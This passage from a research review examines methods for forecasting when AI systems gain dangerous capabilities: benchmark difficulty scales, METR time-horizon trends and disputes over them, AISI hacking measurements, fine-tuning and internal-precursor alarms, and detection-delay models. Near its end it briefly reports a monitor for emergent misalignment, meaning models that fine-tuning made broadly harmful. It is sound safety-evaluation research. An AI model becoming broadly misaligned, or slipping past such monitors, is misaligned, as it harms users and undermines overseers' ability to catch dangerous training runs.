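*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the research organisation Epoch AI with colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents one of the widest scales. It applies the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope corresponds to a task's discrimination. The researchers used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Two benchmarks that share no models can still go on the same scale if other benchmarks link them, so the researchers kept only models with results on at least four. They fitted the values by minimising squared error, with a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the units, they gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

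On this scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and extending that line gives a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028. The researchers converted this into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The conversion explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of existing models' horizons, but METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so no one has tested it anywhere near 17 weeks.

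Extending the line from the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The researchers chose that date because it was close to the worst case.

They think the scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them lie on the flat, lower part of the curve. This warning matters more for capabilities that score zero. When scores are near zero, one answer can change a forecast by almost three years. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, a model with a capability of 2.10 answers two correctly, and a model with 2.65 answers four. The curve through these two scores gives a difficulty of 5.7, so if capability rises by 0.55 units a year, models would reach 50% in about 5.5 years. If the weaker model had answered one question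 instead of two, the difficulty would be 4.2 and models would reach 50% in 2.8 years.

A single number for capability also hides specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A model trained heavily on hacking could pass a hacking test well before one would expect from its general capability.

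The researchers also tested whether the scale could be used to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated scores in which capability began to grow twice as fast, then fitted a line with one bend and raised an alarm if the slope increased enough at the bend. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in five contained a real acceleration, about 60% of alarms would be false even if the method caught every acceleration. On the real scores, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast, just below the alarm threshold of 2.

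Short extrapolations are safer. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used combined benchmark scores to predict that the model would have a METR time horizon of 16 hours. The scores explained 97.7% of the variation in time horizon among 14 earlier reasoning models. METR could not check the prediction closely because its tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The prediction was only a third higher than the 12 hours of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, so it provides little evidence about forecasts several doublings ahead.

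### Where longer tasks are not much harder

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. Using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, they fitted one curve from human time to difficulty for all the models. The curve could bend anywhere, but difficulty could never fall as human time rose.

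Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Models therefore needed much less improvement to extend their horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flexible curve also predicted results better. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted how the AI models would do on them. Both of their statistical models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, though some differences were small. Much of the gain was in predictions for GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the flexible and straight-line versions gave nearly the same success rates.

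This is reassuring about METR's recent estimates. The overall trend also looks sound, because when the two statisticians plotted their ability estimates directly, without converting them to human time, the result almost matched METR's chart after rescaling. The flat stretch mainly affects how to interpret a given increase in the horizon.

There may be more flat or steep stretches among unsolved tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same line. Since 2023, METR's horizon has doubled about every 131 days, so going from 30 to 300 hours would take about 14 months if the line continued. If that stretch were as flat as the one between 2 and 30 minutes, models might complete 300-hour tasks soon after 30-hour ones. If it were twice as steep as the line, the increase would take about 29 months.

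The reanalysis also provides evidence about how a first success is likely to arrive. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. This fits the GPT-5 results, in which the agent completed some tasks of a given length every time and others never.

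### Estimates near the end of the scale

In March 2026, a research note from METR tested how much its own estimates depend on the statistical method. It focused on Opus 4.6, for which few tasks in the set were hard enough to constrain the curve. One experiment changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's task results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

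Because of the shape of METR's usual curve, failures on tasks of a few minutes can lengthen the estimated horizon by hours. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit poorly. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, and there are no tasks above 30 hours to correct that prediction.

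Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| The same correction, with one slope for all models | 7.9 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

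Human times contain large errors, though the correction for them is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than they appear. The correction made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so lowering the horizons of later models would make the recent trend somewhat less steep.

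METR's defence has two parts. The first is to give every model the same slope instead of estimating each one separately. When the author did this, predictions for task families left out of the fit were the most accurate of any method tested. Nguyen and Fithian found much the same and used this version as their baseline. With a shared slope, results from many models determine the shape of the curve, so a few odd failures by one model matter less. A shared slope does not provide evidence about tasks longer than any in the set.

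The published intervals are already wide, often a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative estimates fall inside them. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot* also criticizes the choice of tasks, noting that only 14 covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. But METR calculates the intervals by resampling its own tasks, so they cannot account for a change in the relationship beyond the longest task.

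These disputes affect a forecast less than disagreements about how fast horizons will grow, which can shift the date by years. If horizons double every 131 days, the difference between a 12-hour and a 5.3-hour horizon shifts the date by about five months.

### Four growth curves with the same past

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model to METR's results under four assumptions about how the horizon grows. In the simplest, it doubles at a constant rate, as METR assumes. In the quadratic version, growth speeds up steadily. A power law allows growth to speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four predicted the existing results about equally well but gave very different dates for reaching future horizons at 50% success. The table shows the average forecast, with the 95% interval in brackets.

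| Growth assumption | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

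The constant and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months at the nearer threshold and by 31 months at the farther one. Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its growth curve is correct, so a forecaster who reports only one interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

METR gives reasons for preferring a constant doubling time. On its page of current measurements, it reports that an exponential trend fitted models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one (a hyperbolic trend reaches infinity at a finite date). It also argues that there has been no sign of the slowdown that a levelling-off curve would require. In a reply to Moss, a commenter who works on METR's method thought the other shapes would be a poor fit to data going back to 2019. Moss then added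 METR's older results, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. METR's argument is a good reason not to expect a slowdown soon, but it does not rule out a gradual acceleration.

A second dispute was about horizons at 80% success, which Moss originally concluded METR had overstated by a factor of about ten. The claim rests on the difference between a task of average difficulty for its length and a random task of that length. A model can have an 80% chance of completing the average task but a much lower success rate across all tasks of that length, because the hard ones lower the rate more than the easy ones raise it. Commenters from METR replied that its method is already closer to measuring success on a random task, and Moss accepted that the original post had described the method wrongly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons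 about twice as long as METR's, possibly because it treated tasks separately if their human completion times were only estimates.

In Moss's model, switching from the average task to a random one delays the date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve.

### The cyber trend that two models overtook

AISI's measurements of hacking ability were a direct test of how long such a trend can last. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for progress since late 2024. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

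AISI measured the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, using a set of self-contained hacking problems separate from its simulated networks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. Eight hours is about five doublings from there, so a forecaster would have predicted that a model would reach it in 39 months at the November rate or 23 months at the February rate. In May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt.

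This comparison is rough because there were only six long tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. If the six were a random sample of long hacking tasks, the models' true success rate could be as low as 61%, below the 80% threshold, by the same formula that turns a run of failures into a bound. AISI says a larger sample could move the estimates in either direction. The longest task was 12 hours, so the results can't show how quickly the models' success would decline on longer ones.

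The token budget also affects the trend. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, although it allowed up to 100 million on its simulated networks. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time without it. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Newer models also benefit more from extra tokens, so the trend under the limit probably understates how fast ability was growing for anyone willing to pay for more tokens.

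The February estimate had looked stable before the two new models appeared. When any one model was left out, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single past result therefore determined the trend, but this check could not show whether the trend would continue. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction, and in May it said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

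The start date of a trend can matter as much as its shape. In METR's updated results, the doubling time was 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. For a task five doublings away, these rates give forecasts of 32, 22 and 15 months. Epoch AI's scale also showed faster growth from 2024, so a forecaster who used the longest history to get the most data would have underestimated how fast models would improve. But using only the latest results leaves few models to fit and raises the risk of mistaking a temporary jump for a lasting change.

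### Replacing the test

Any long-running scale eventually needs harder tasks, and changing the tasks can change the scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that the same score on two different sets of questions can represent different levels of ability. A forecaster therefore needs to link the old scale to the new one, and any error in that link will distort the trend.

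In January 2026, METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it changed 53 of the others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had timed human attempts. The new time horizon estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but they shifted in a consistent pattern.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
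|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The time horizon grew 34-fold from the second GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones. Both figures compare the same two models, and METR found that its move to new testing software explained only a small part of the difference.

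Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the effect with seven AI systems that had results on both versions. The link was a straight line between logarithms:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + β · log₂(old horizon)

If β equals 1, every horizon changes by the same percentage and the doubling time stays the same. If β is larger than 1, the new scale widens the differences between models, and progress looks faster. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one system gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.275.

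METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found on the new tasks. The interval for β gives doubling times from 119 to 162 days, so a forecast for a task five doublings away on the new scale could range from 20 to 27 months from uncertainty in the link alone. A forecaster who joined old and new scores without a link would count part of the change in tasks as progress.

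Seven systems are too few to settle the size of this effect. Costa calculates that detecting a departure of 10% from β = 1 would take about 31 shared systems with the same spread and noise. The method also ignores the error in the old horizons. β does not show which version is right. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

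The form of the link can matter even more when the new test differs greatly from the old one. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The slope was 0.98 when the scores were converted to log odds, 1.31 with raw percentages, and 1.98 with logarithms of the scores. So whether the new test appeared to stretch the scale depended on which form was used, and six systems were too few to settle that choice.

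### Anchor tasks and too few models

The standard remedy is to keep some tasks in both versions as anchors. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Growing Pains* (2026), using benchmark results from about 400 models. Each time they added a dataset, they estimated the difficulty of its questions while holding the values for earlier anchor questions fixed. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within two or three percentage points and largely preserved their ranking. The error stayed low as they added more datasets.

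This is good evidence that anchors can keep a large set of ordinary benchmarks on one scale, but dangerous-capability tests are much smaller. METR has 228 tasks in total, while Habba and colleagues used 100 anchors from each dataset. They also found that 25 models were enough for reliable results on one of their two collections, but that the other needed roughly 100. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 models for METR's tasks.

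Simulations suggest that this shortage is a general problem. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results under 18,000 combinations of conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The older methods could be too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable estimates for individual questions and unreliable rankings of AI models when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, since developers release a few models at a time and several may have nearly the same ability.

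Some researchers think IRT is still much better than simple averages. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated tests in which models had attempted different tasks, and found that IRT recovered the models' true ranking where simple averages did not. But the paper acknowledges that the simulated results came from an IRT model, which favours IRT. The study supports using IRT to compare existing models when many results are missing, but it does not test whether the scale extends to harder tasks.

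More detailed results can partly make up for having few models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) records which option a model chose on each multiple-choice question, instead of only whether it was right. This predicted results better than ordinary IRT for every number of models tested, including small numbers. The method might help with multiple-choice tests of biology or chemistry, where two models can choose different wrong answers to the same question, but an agent that fails at an attack hasn't chosen from a fixed list of options.

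Another approach is to link versions through shared models instead of shared tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes this as especially robust when every model answers every question. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Costa recommends retesting a fixed set of open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can keep running. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's audit had a METR horizon. Such a set would make the middle of the scale more stable but help less at the top if the open models failed the hardest tasks.

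*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) extends the scale as models improve. When a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, the method generates questions near the limit of what that model can do and adds them to the same scale. This keeps measurements of ability precise and could give forecasters a scale with fewer gaps between levels of difficulty. But the original scale keeps only questions on which at least one model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, so a task that every model fails would not be included until some model started to pass it.

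### Tasks without an automatic check

A difficulty scale may be hardest to extend to a different kind of task. A program can check the results of METR's earlier tasks. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

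In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is another zero, and it occurred while performance on other tasks was still improving rapidly. A forecaster could time people designing evaluations and place the task on METR's scale, but to predict a date they would have to assume that an hour of this work is as hard for AI as an hour of programming. These results suggest that it is harder, but they don't show by how much.

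## How early each method has detected an onset

A forecaster who can't extend a difficulty scale to a new kind of task can instead train weak models on the task and see how close they are to succeeding. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) based a forecast on this idea in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* and measured how much warning it gave. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Gunner Howe measured the warning from signals inside small models and also counted false alarms. Most other researchers have reported how accurate their forecasts were, but not how far ahead of an onset they came.

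### Moving the onset by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task can raise its score above zero. Snell and colleagues found that with more examples, weaker models began to succeed. A forecaster can measure how the onset shifts as the amount of data grows, then extrapolate to almost no data to estimate how strong a future model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss *L*, which falls as the model improves. For a given amount of fine-tuning data, they assumed that the score stays at a floor *B* until the loss drops below some value *E*, and then rises in a straight line with slope *A*:

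score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*E* is therefore the onset. They modelled its dependence on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, with an "emergence law":

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (ln *D*)^α + *C*

They fitted *k*, α, *C*, *A* and *B* jointly to the results of many fine-tuning runs. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so for the final forecast they set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

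Suppose α = 1, *k* = 0.05 and *C* = 1.75, and the developer's best model has a loss of 2.0.

| Fine-tuning examples | Loss at which models begin to succeed |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 |
| 250 | 2.03 |
| 5 (ordinary prompt) | 1.83 |

The developer can observe the first three onsets because its saved copies from earlier in training have losses above and below each one. The last row is the forecast, which depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A curve with α = 2 that matches the one used here at 250 and 4,000 examples differs from it by less than 0.01 at 1,000 examples, but puts the final onset at 1.93. Results with very little fine-tuning data are the most useful for telling such curves apart. When Snell and colleagues left out the three smallest datasets for one benchmark, their forecast error rose from 0.06 to 1.5.

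They tested the method on the OpenLLaMA open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using four benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (recognising grammatical sentences). The smallest model scored at or near the floor on all four. Using only copies of that model, they forecast the loss at which the two larger ones would begin to succeed. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true value. With all the data from the smallest model, the errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.064. Three forecasts were slightly too early, which is the safer direction, and the one for CoLA was too late.

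To measure lead time, the researchers withheld the most recent copies of the small model and repeated the forecast. The earliest successful forecast for MMLU used models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to rise above the floor. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

These figures are close to a best case. The researchers could tell which forecasts had succeeded only because the larger models already existed. Of the 16 forecasts they made with one to four of the latest copies withheld, 10 missed by more than 0.1. On GSM8K, the forecast succeeded with four copies withheld but narrowly failed with three, so the longest lead is partly luck.

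The 0.1 tolerance is also large compared with the lead times. In Meta's LLaMA 2 series, where every model trained on the same amount of text, a difference of 0.1 separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one. The larger model used 2.6 times as much compute, a factor greater than the lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA. The actual errors were usually smaller than 0.1, but a forecaster would not know that in advance.

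All four abilities appeared, so the study provides no false-alarm rate. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they could not check, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three open models, the researchers predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widened the interval to 225 to 830 billion. No one appears to have published an independent test of the method since.

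Fine-tuning on a dangerous task would require training examples. The most informative datasets in these experiments often had a few hundred, and a few hundred complete attacks on company networks would be hard to collect and dangerous to keep. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the onset. It may speed up a change inside the model that ordinary training would eventually produce, or it may bring out an ability the model already has.

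### From compute to months

A safety team needs to know how many months a warning of "4.3 times less compute" represents. If the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year, a lead of *m* times the compute lasts

months = 12 · ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The ranges in the last column come from Epoch AI's 90% interval for that factor, which is 4 to 6.

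| Benchmark | Lead in compute | Lead at 5 times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 10.9 months | 9.8–12.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10.1 months | 9.1–11.8 |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 6.2 months | 5.6–7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 4.8 months | 4.3–5.6 |

Five to eleven months would be enough time to strengthen some safeguards. But the conversion assumes that models improve only through more compute. If better training methods also doubled what each unit of compute achieves every year, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and the longest lead, from MMLU, would shrink to under eight months. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that runs will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the MMLU lead would lengthen to about 16 months.

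A developer's next model could also pass an onset beyond the range of any forecast from the current model if it used ten times as much compute. The developer could still fine-tune saved copies of the new model during training, but this would give weeks or months of warning at most, and each round of fine-tuning and testing would take up some of that time.

Forecasts can reach much further ahead once some models have succeeded at a task, so the hard part is forecasting before any have. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues could forecast pass rates on school maths problems from models with about 100 times less compute than the target, a lead of nearly three years if compute grows fivefold a year. Snell and colleagues compare their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with 1,000 times less compute on tasks that small models could already sometimes do.

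### A precursor inside small transformers

Howe studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence because researchers already knew that an induction head can't work until another head has learned to attend to the previous token. Howe measured how strongly any head in a model's first layer attended to the previous token, and issued a warning when this score reached 0.10. Howe defined the onset as when the model predicted repeated text better by a fixed margin in two successive tests.

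In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, the alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the onset, or about 15% of the time the model took to reach it. The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order of the onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible. In at least one run it came after the onset. The loss alarm detected the jump as it was happening, a difference in timing that the correlations alone don't show.

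*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) predicts the timing from training settings such as the batch size and how often text repeats. This method gives the same date for all 30 of Howe's models. Their onsets all fell within 1,750 steps of each other, so a date in the middle of that range would be wrong by at most 875 steps. The forecaster would have that date before training began. For many safety decisions, a rough date that early would be more useful than a precise one just before the onset.

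Howe then published the alarm's exact rule before training the models that would test it. The rule forecast an onset between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was right for all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

The fixed interval worked partly because these changes left the overall pace of learning much the same. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between alarm and onset more than doubled. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the onset, with a median of 84%:

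onset ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm

Howe found this rule after seeing the data, so it had to be tested on new runs. With the allowed range fixed in advance at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, the rule was right for all five new runs, which used a different learning rate from any earlier run.

If the same ratio held for a large model trained over 90 days, this kind of warning would come two weeks before an ability that formed on the last day, and about a day and a half before one that formed on day 10. The developer could pause training in that time, but a government could do very little.

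### An alarm that fired every time

The previous-token signal was a reliable alarm partly because, in Howe's first artificial language, attending to the previous token helped only when text repeated. Otherwise, each next token depended only on the current one. Models trained without any repetition never developed the signal.

Howe then designed a language to defeat the alarm, in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even in text that never repeated. Howe trained ten models that could never learn to continue repeated sequences, and the alarm fired in all ten because they had developed the same component for another purpose.

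A combined alarm, which required both the internal signal and an early improvement in behaviour at the same test, did not fire in any of the ten blocked runs. In runs where the ability did appear, it fired a median of 1,900 steps early. Across both languages, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 runs that could not gain the ability. By the zero-success formula, the false-alarm rate for runs like these could still be as high as 9%.

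This failure is a serious concern for monitoring large models, because a component that helps with hacking may also help with ordinary programming. A developer would need to know every use of the component to predict when the alarm would be wrong. Howe could train comparison models that were certain never to gain the ability, but a developer usually trains one large model and has nothing to compare it with.

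Such alarms can fail when training changes, as a separate set of 466 runs shows. These models first memorised their training examples and only much later learned a rule that worked on new ones, a delayed jump called grokking. On handwritten digits, an alarm that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms among runs that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and applied it to runs with altered training, it lost its lead. The changes disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms. On arithmetic tasks, no alarm worked with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less, because some runs that never succeeded showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before their onsets.

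### Larger models and other changes in behaviour

The previous-token signal also appeared before the ability in larger public models. Howe found this order in seven series from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. In one OLMo 2 series, the signal was present after 1 billion tokens of training, and the ability appeared by the next public copy, at 21 billion. The copies are too far apart to show how long before the ability the signal appeared.

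Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used the same signal to predict when onsets would occur. In five Pythia models, the time to the onset was about 1.24 times the time to the precursor. Dong fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. All six predictions were within 25% of the actual time, with a median error of 5%. A version that needed only one measurement, after 0.36% of training, had a median error of 12.8%.

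This test was easier than it sounds, because the five Pythia series that Howe examined all gained the ability at the same public copy, after about 2.1 billion tokens. A forecaster who guessed that every Pythia model would behave like the others would probably have come fairly close. All six models gained the ability, so the test could not measure false alarms. The result is still some evidence that the ratio holds beyond two-layer models, because Dong measured nearly the same value, 1.244, in OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training data.

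These results are compatible with the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that abilities emerge at random times, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. The random seed can determine when the precursor forms, and forecasters can then use the precursor to predict the ability.

One monitor for emergent misalignment usually gave no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful, and defined danger as a rate of misaligned answers above 6%. Among the 24 runs in which both the alarm and the danger occurred, the alarm came early in 4, at the same step in 16, and late in 4, so the median lead was zero. The false positive rate was 2%, and all the false positives were in runs that later became dangerous. The monitor would still be useful for stopping a bad training run promptly.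 However, it tracked a change in behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about capabilities.

### The delay when tests detect only what already exists

Without a forecast, evaluators rely on tests of the dangerous capability itself, which can detect it only after a model has it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled the resulting delay mathematically. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale, *y*, from mild to severe. The tests at each level have a sensitivity *r*(*y*), the rate at which they reveal that a model has reached that level. Tests for levels above the model's true level never give a positive result. The evaluator's estimate of the model's level is the highest level any test has revealed.

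Suppose a government wants to know when models pass a danger threshold *y**, and the true level has reached *y*ₜ. The crossing stays hidden only if every test between the two misses, which happens with probability

P(not detected) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), from *u* = *y** to *y*ₜ

In the researchers' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one unit per period. The sensitivities are invented. The table's "strong" tests have a sensitivity of 2 per unit and its "weak" tests have 0.5. In the last two rows, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests.

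| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay if detected, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Less than 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6 | 41% | 1.3 |

A lack of hard tests does the most damage when the easier tests are also weak. The last row has a shorter average delay than the second only because the average leaves out the many crossings that nobody notices. If the threshold is above the level where testing drops off, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, whether the easier tests are strong or weak.

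Building only the hardest tests doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators then see nothing until the danger is severe. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing above level 6, the average delay grew by about one period. The estimate was also far too low before detection, so nobody would have seen a trend approaching the threshold. They recommend splitting the budget between tests near current abilities and tests well beyond them.

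In the model, missed detections also make forecasts too late. With a constant sensitivity *r*, the estimate settles at about 1/*r* below the true level. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate is two units too low, so a forecaster who extends its trend would predict the crossing two periods late. If sensitivity falls as capabilities grow, the gap widens, the estimated trend is flatter than the true one, and the forecast is even later.

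Bova and colleagues do not claim to know how sensitive any real test is, and they discuss why published evaluations make this hard to estimate. They also assume that tests never give a false positive, so their model can't compare methods by their false alarms. Its most useful result is probably that the best possible lead time is zero unless someone forecasts from the tests that AI models already pass.

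### Lead times and false alarms compared

The table lists a lead time only where a study measured the interval between an alarm and an onset. An empty cell means that none of the studies named in the row, or in the text about that method, reported one.

| Method | What it detected or forecast | Lead time | False alarms | Model size | Forecast made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Differences between models that failed the same attacks | | | Up to leading commercial models | |
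| Likelihoods (Patel and colleagues) | Later accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks | | | 7 billion parameters | No |
| Repeated sampling (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues) | Pass rates of a larger model | | | Up to 12 billion | No |
| Difficulty ladders (Donahue) | Time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview | | | Leading commercial model | Yes |
| Censored-data models | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Onset on four benchmarks | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, or about 5 to 11 months | | Forecast from 3 billion, checked up to 13 billion | No; one forecast in advance, unchecked |
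| Internal precursors (Howe) | Onset of continuing repeated sequences | Median 975 steps, about 15% of the time to onset | Combined alarm: 0 of 33 blocked runs; simple alarm: 10 of 10 in one language | Two layers | Yes, in three blind tests |
| Internal precursors (Dong) | Same ability | About 19% of the time to onset | | Up to 1 billion | Rule fixed first, but the models already existed |

Fine-tuning has the best evidence of a long lead, while internal precursors have the best evidence on false alarms. Their lead times are hard to compare because fine-tuning's is measured across models and the precursors' within a single training run. If the precursors' 1.19 ratio also held across models, it would correspond to only about 1.3 months of growth in compute.

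Partial credit has been measured on the systems that matter most, but the step counts from AISI's simulated networks came with no published forecast of the first completion. A straight line through those counts would have predicted it almost four years too late. Likelihood scores have given the longest-range forecasts within a training run. Patel and colleagues used them to predict accuracy after 18 times as much training, but they forecast the final score, not when it would start to rise. Hu and colleagues did not measure how much earlier PassUntil, their repeated-sampling method, would reveal an onset than an ordinary test would.

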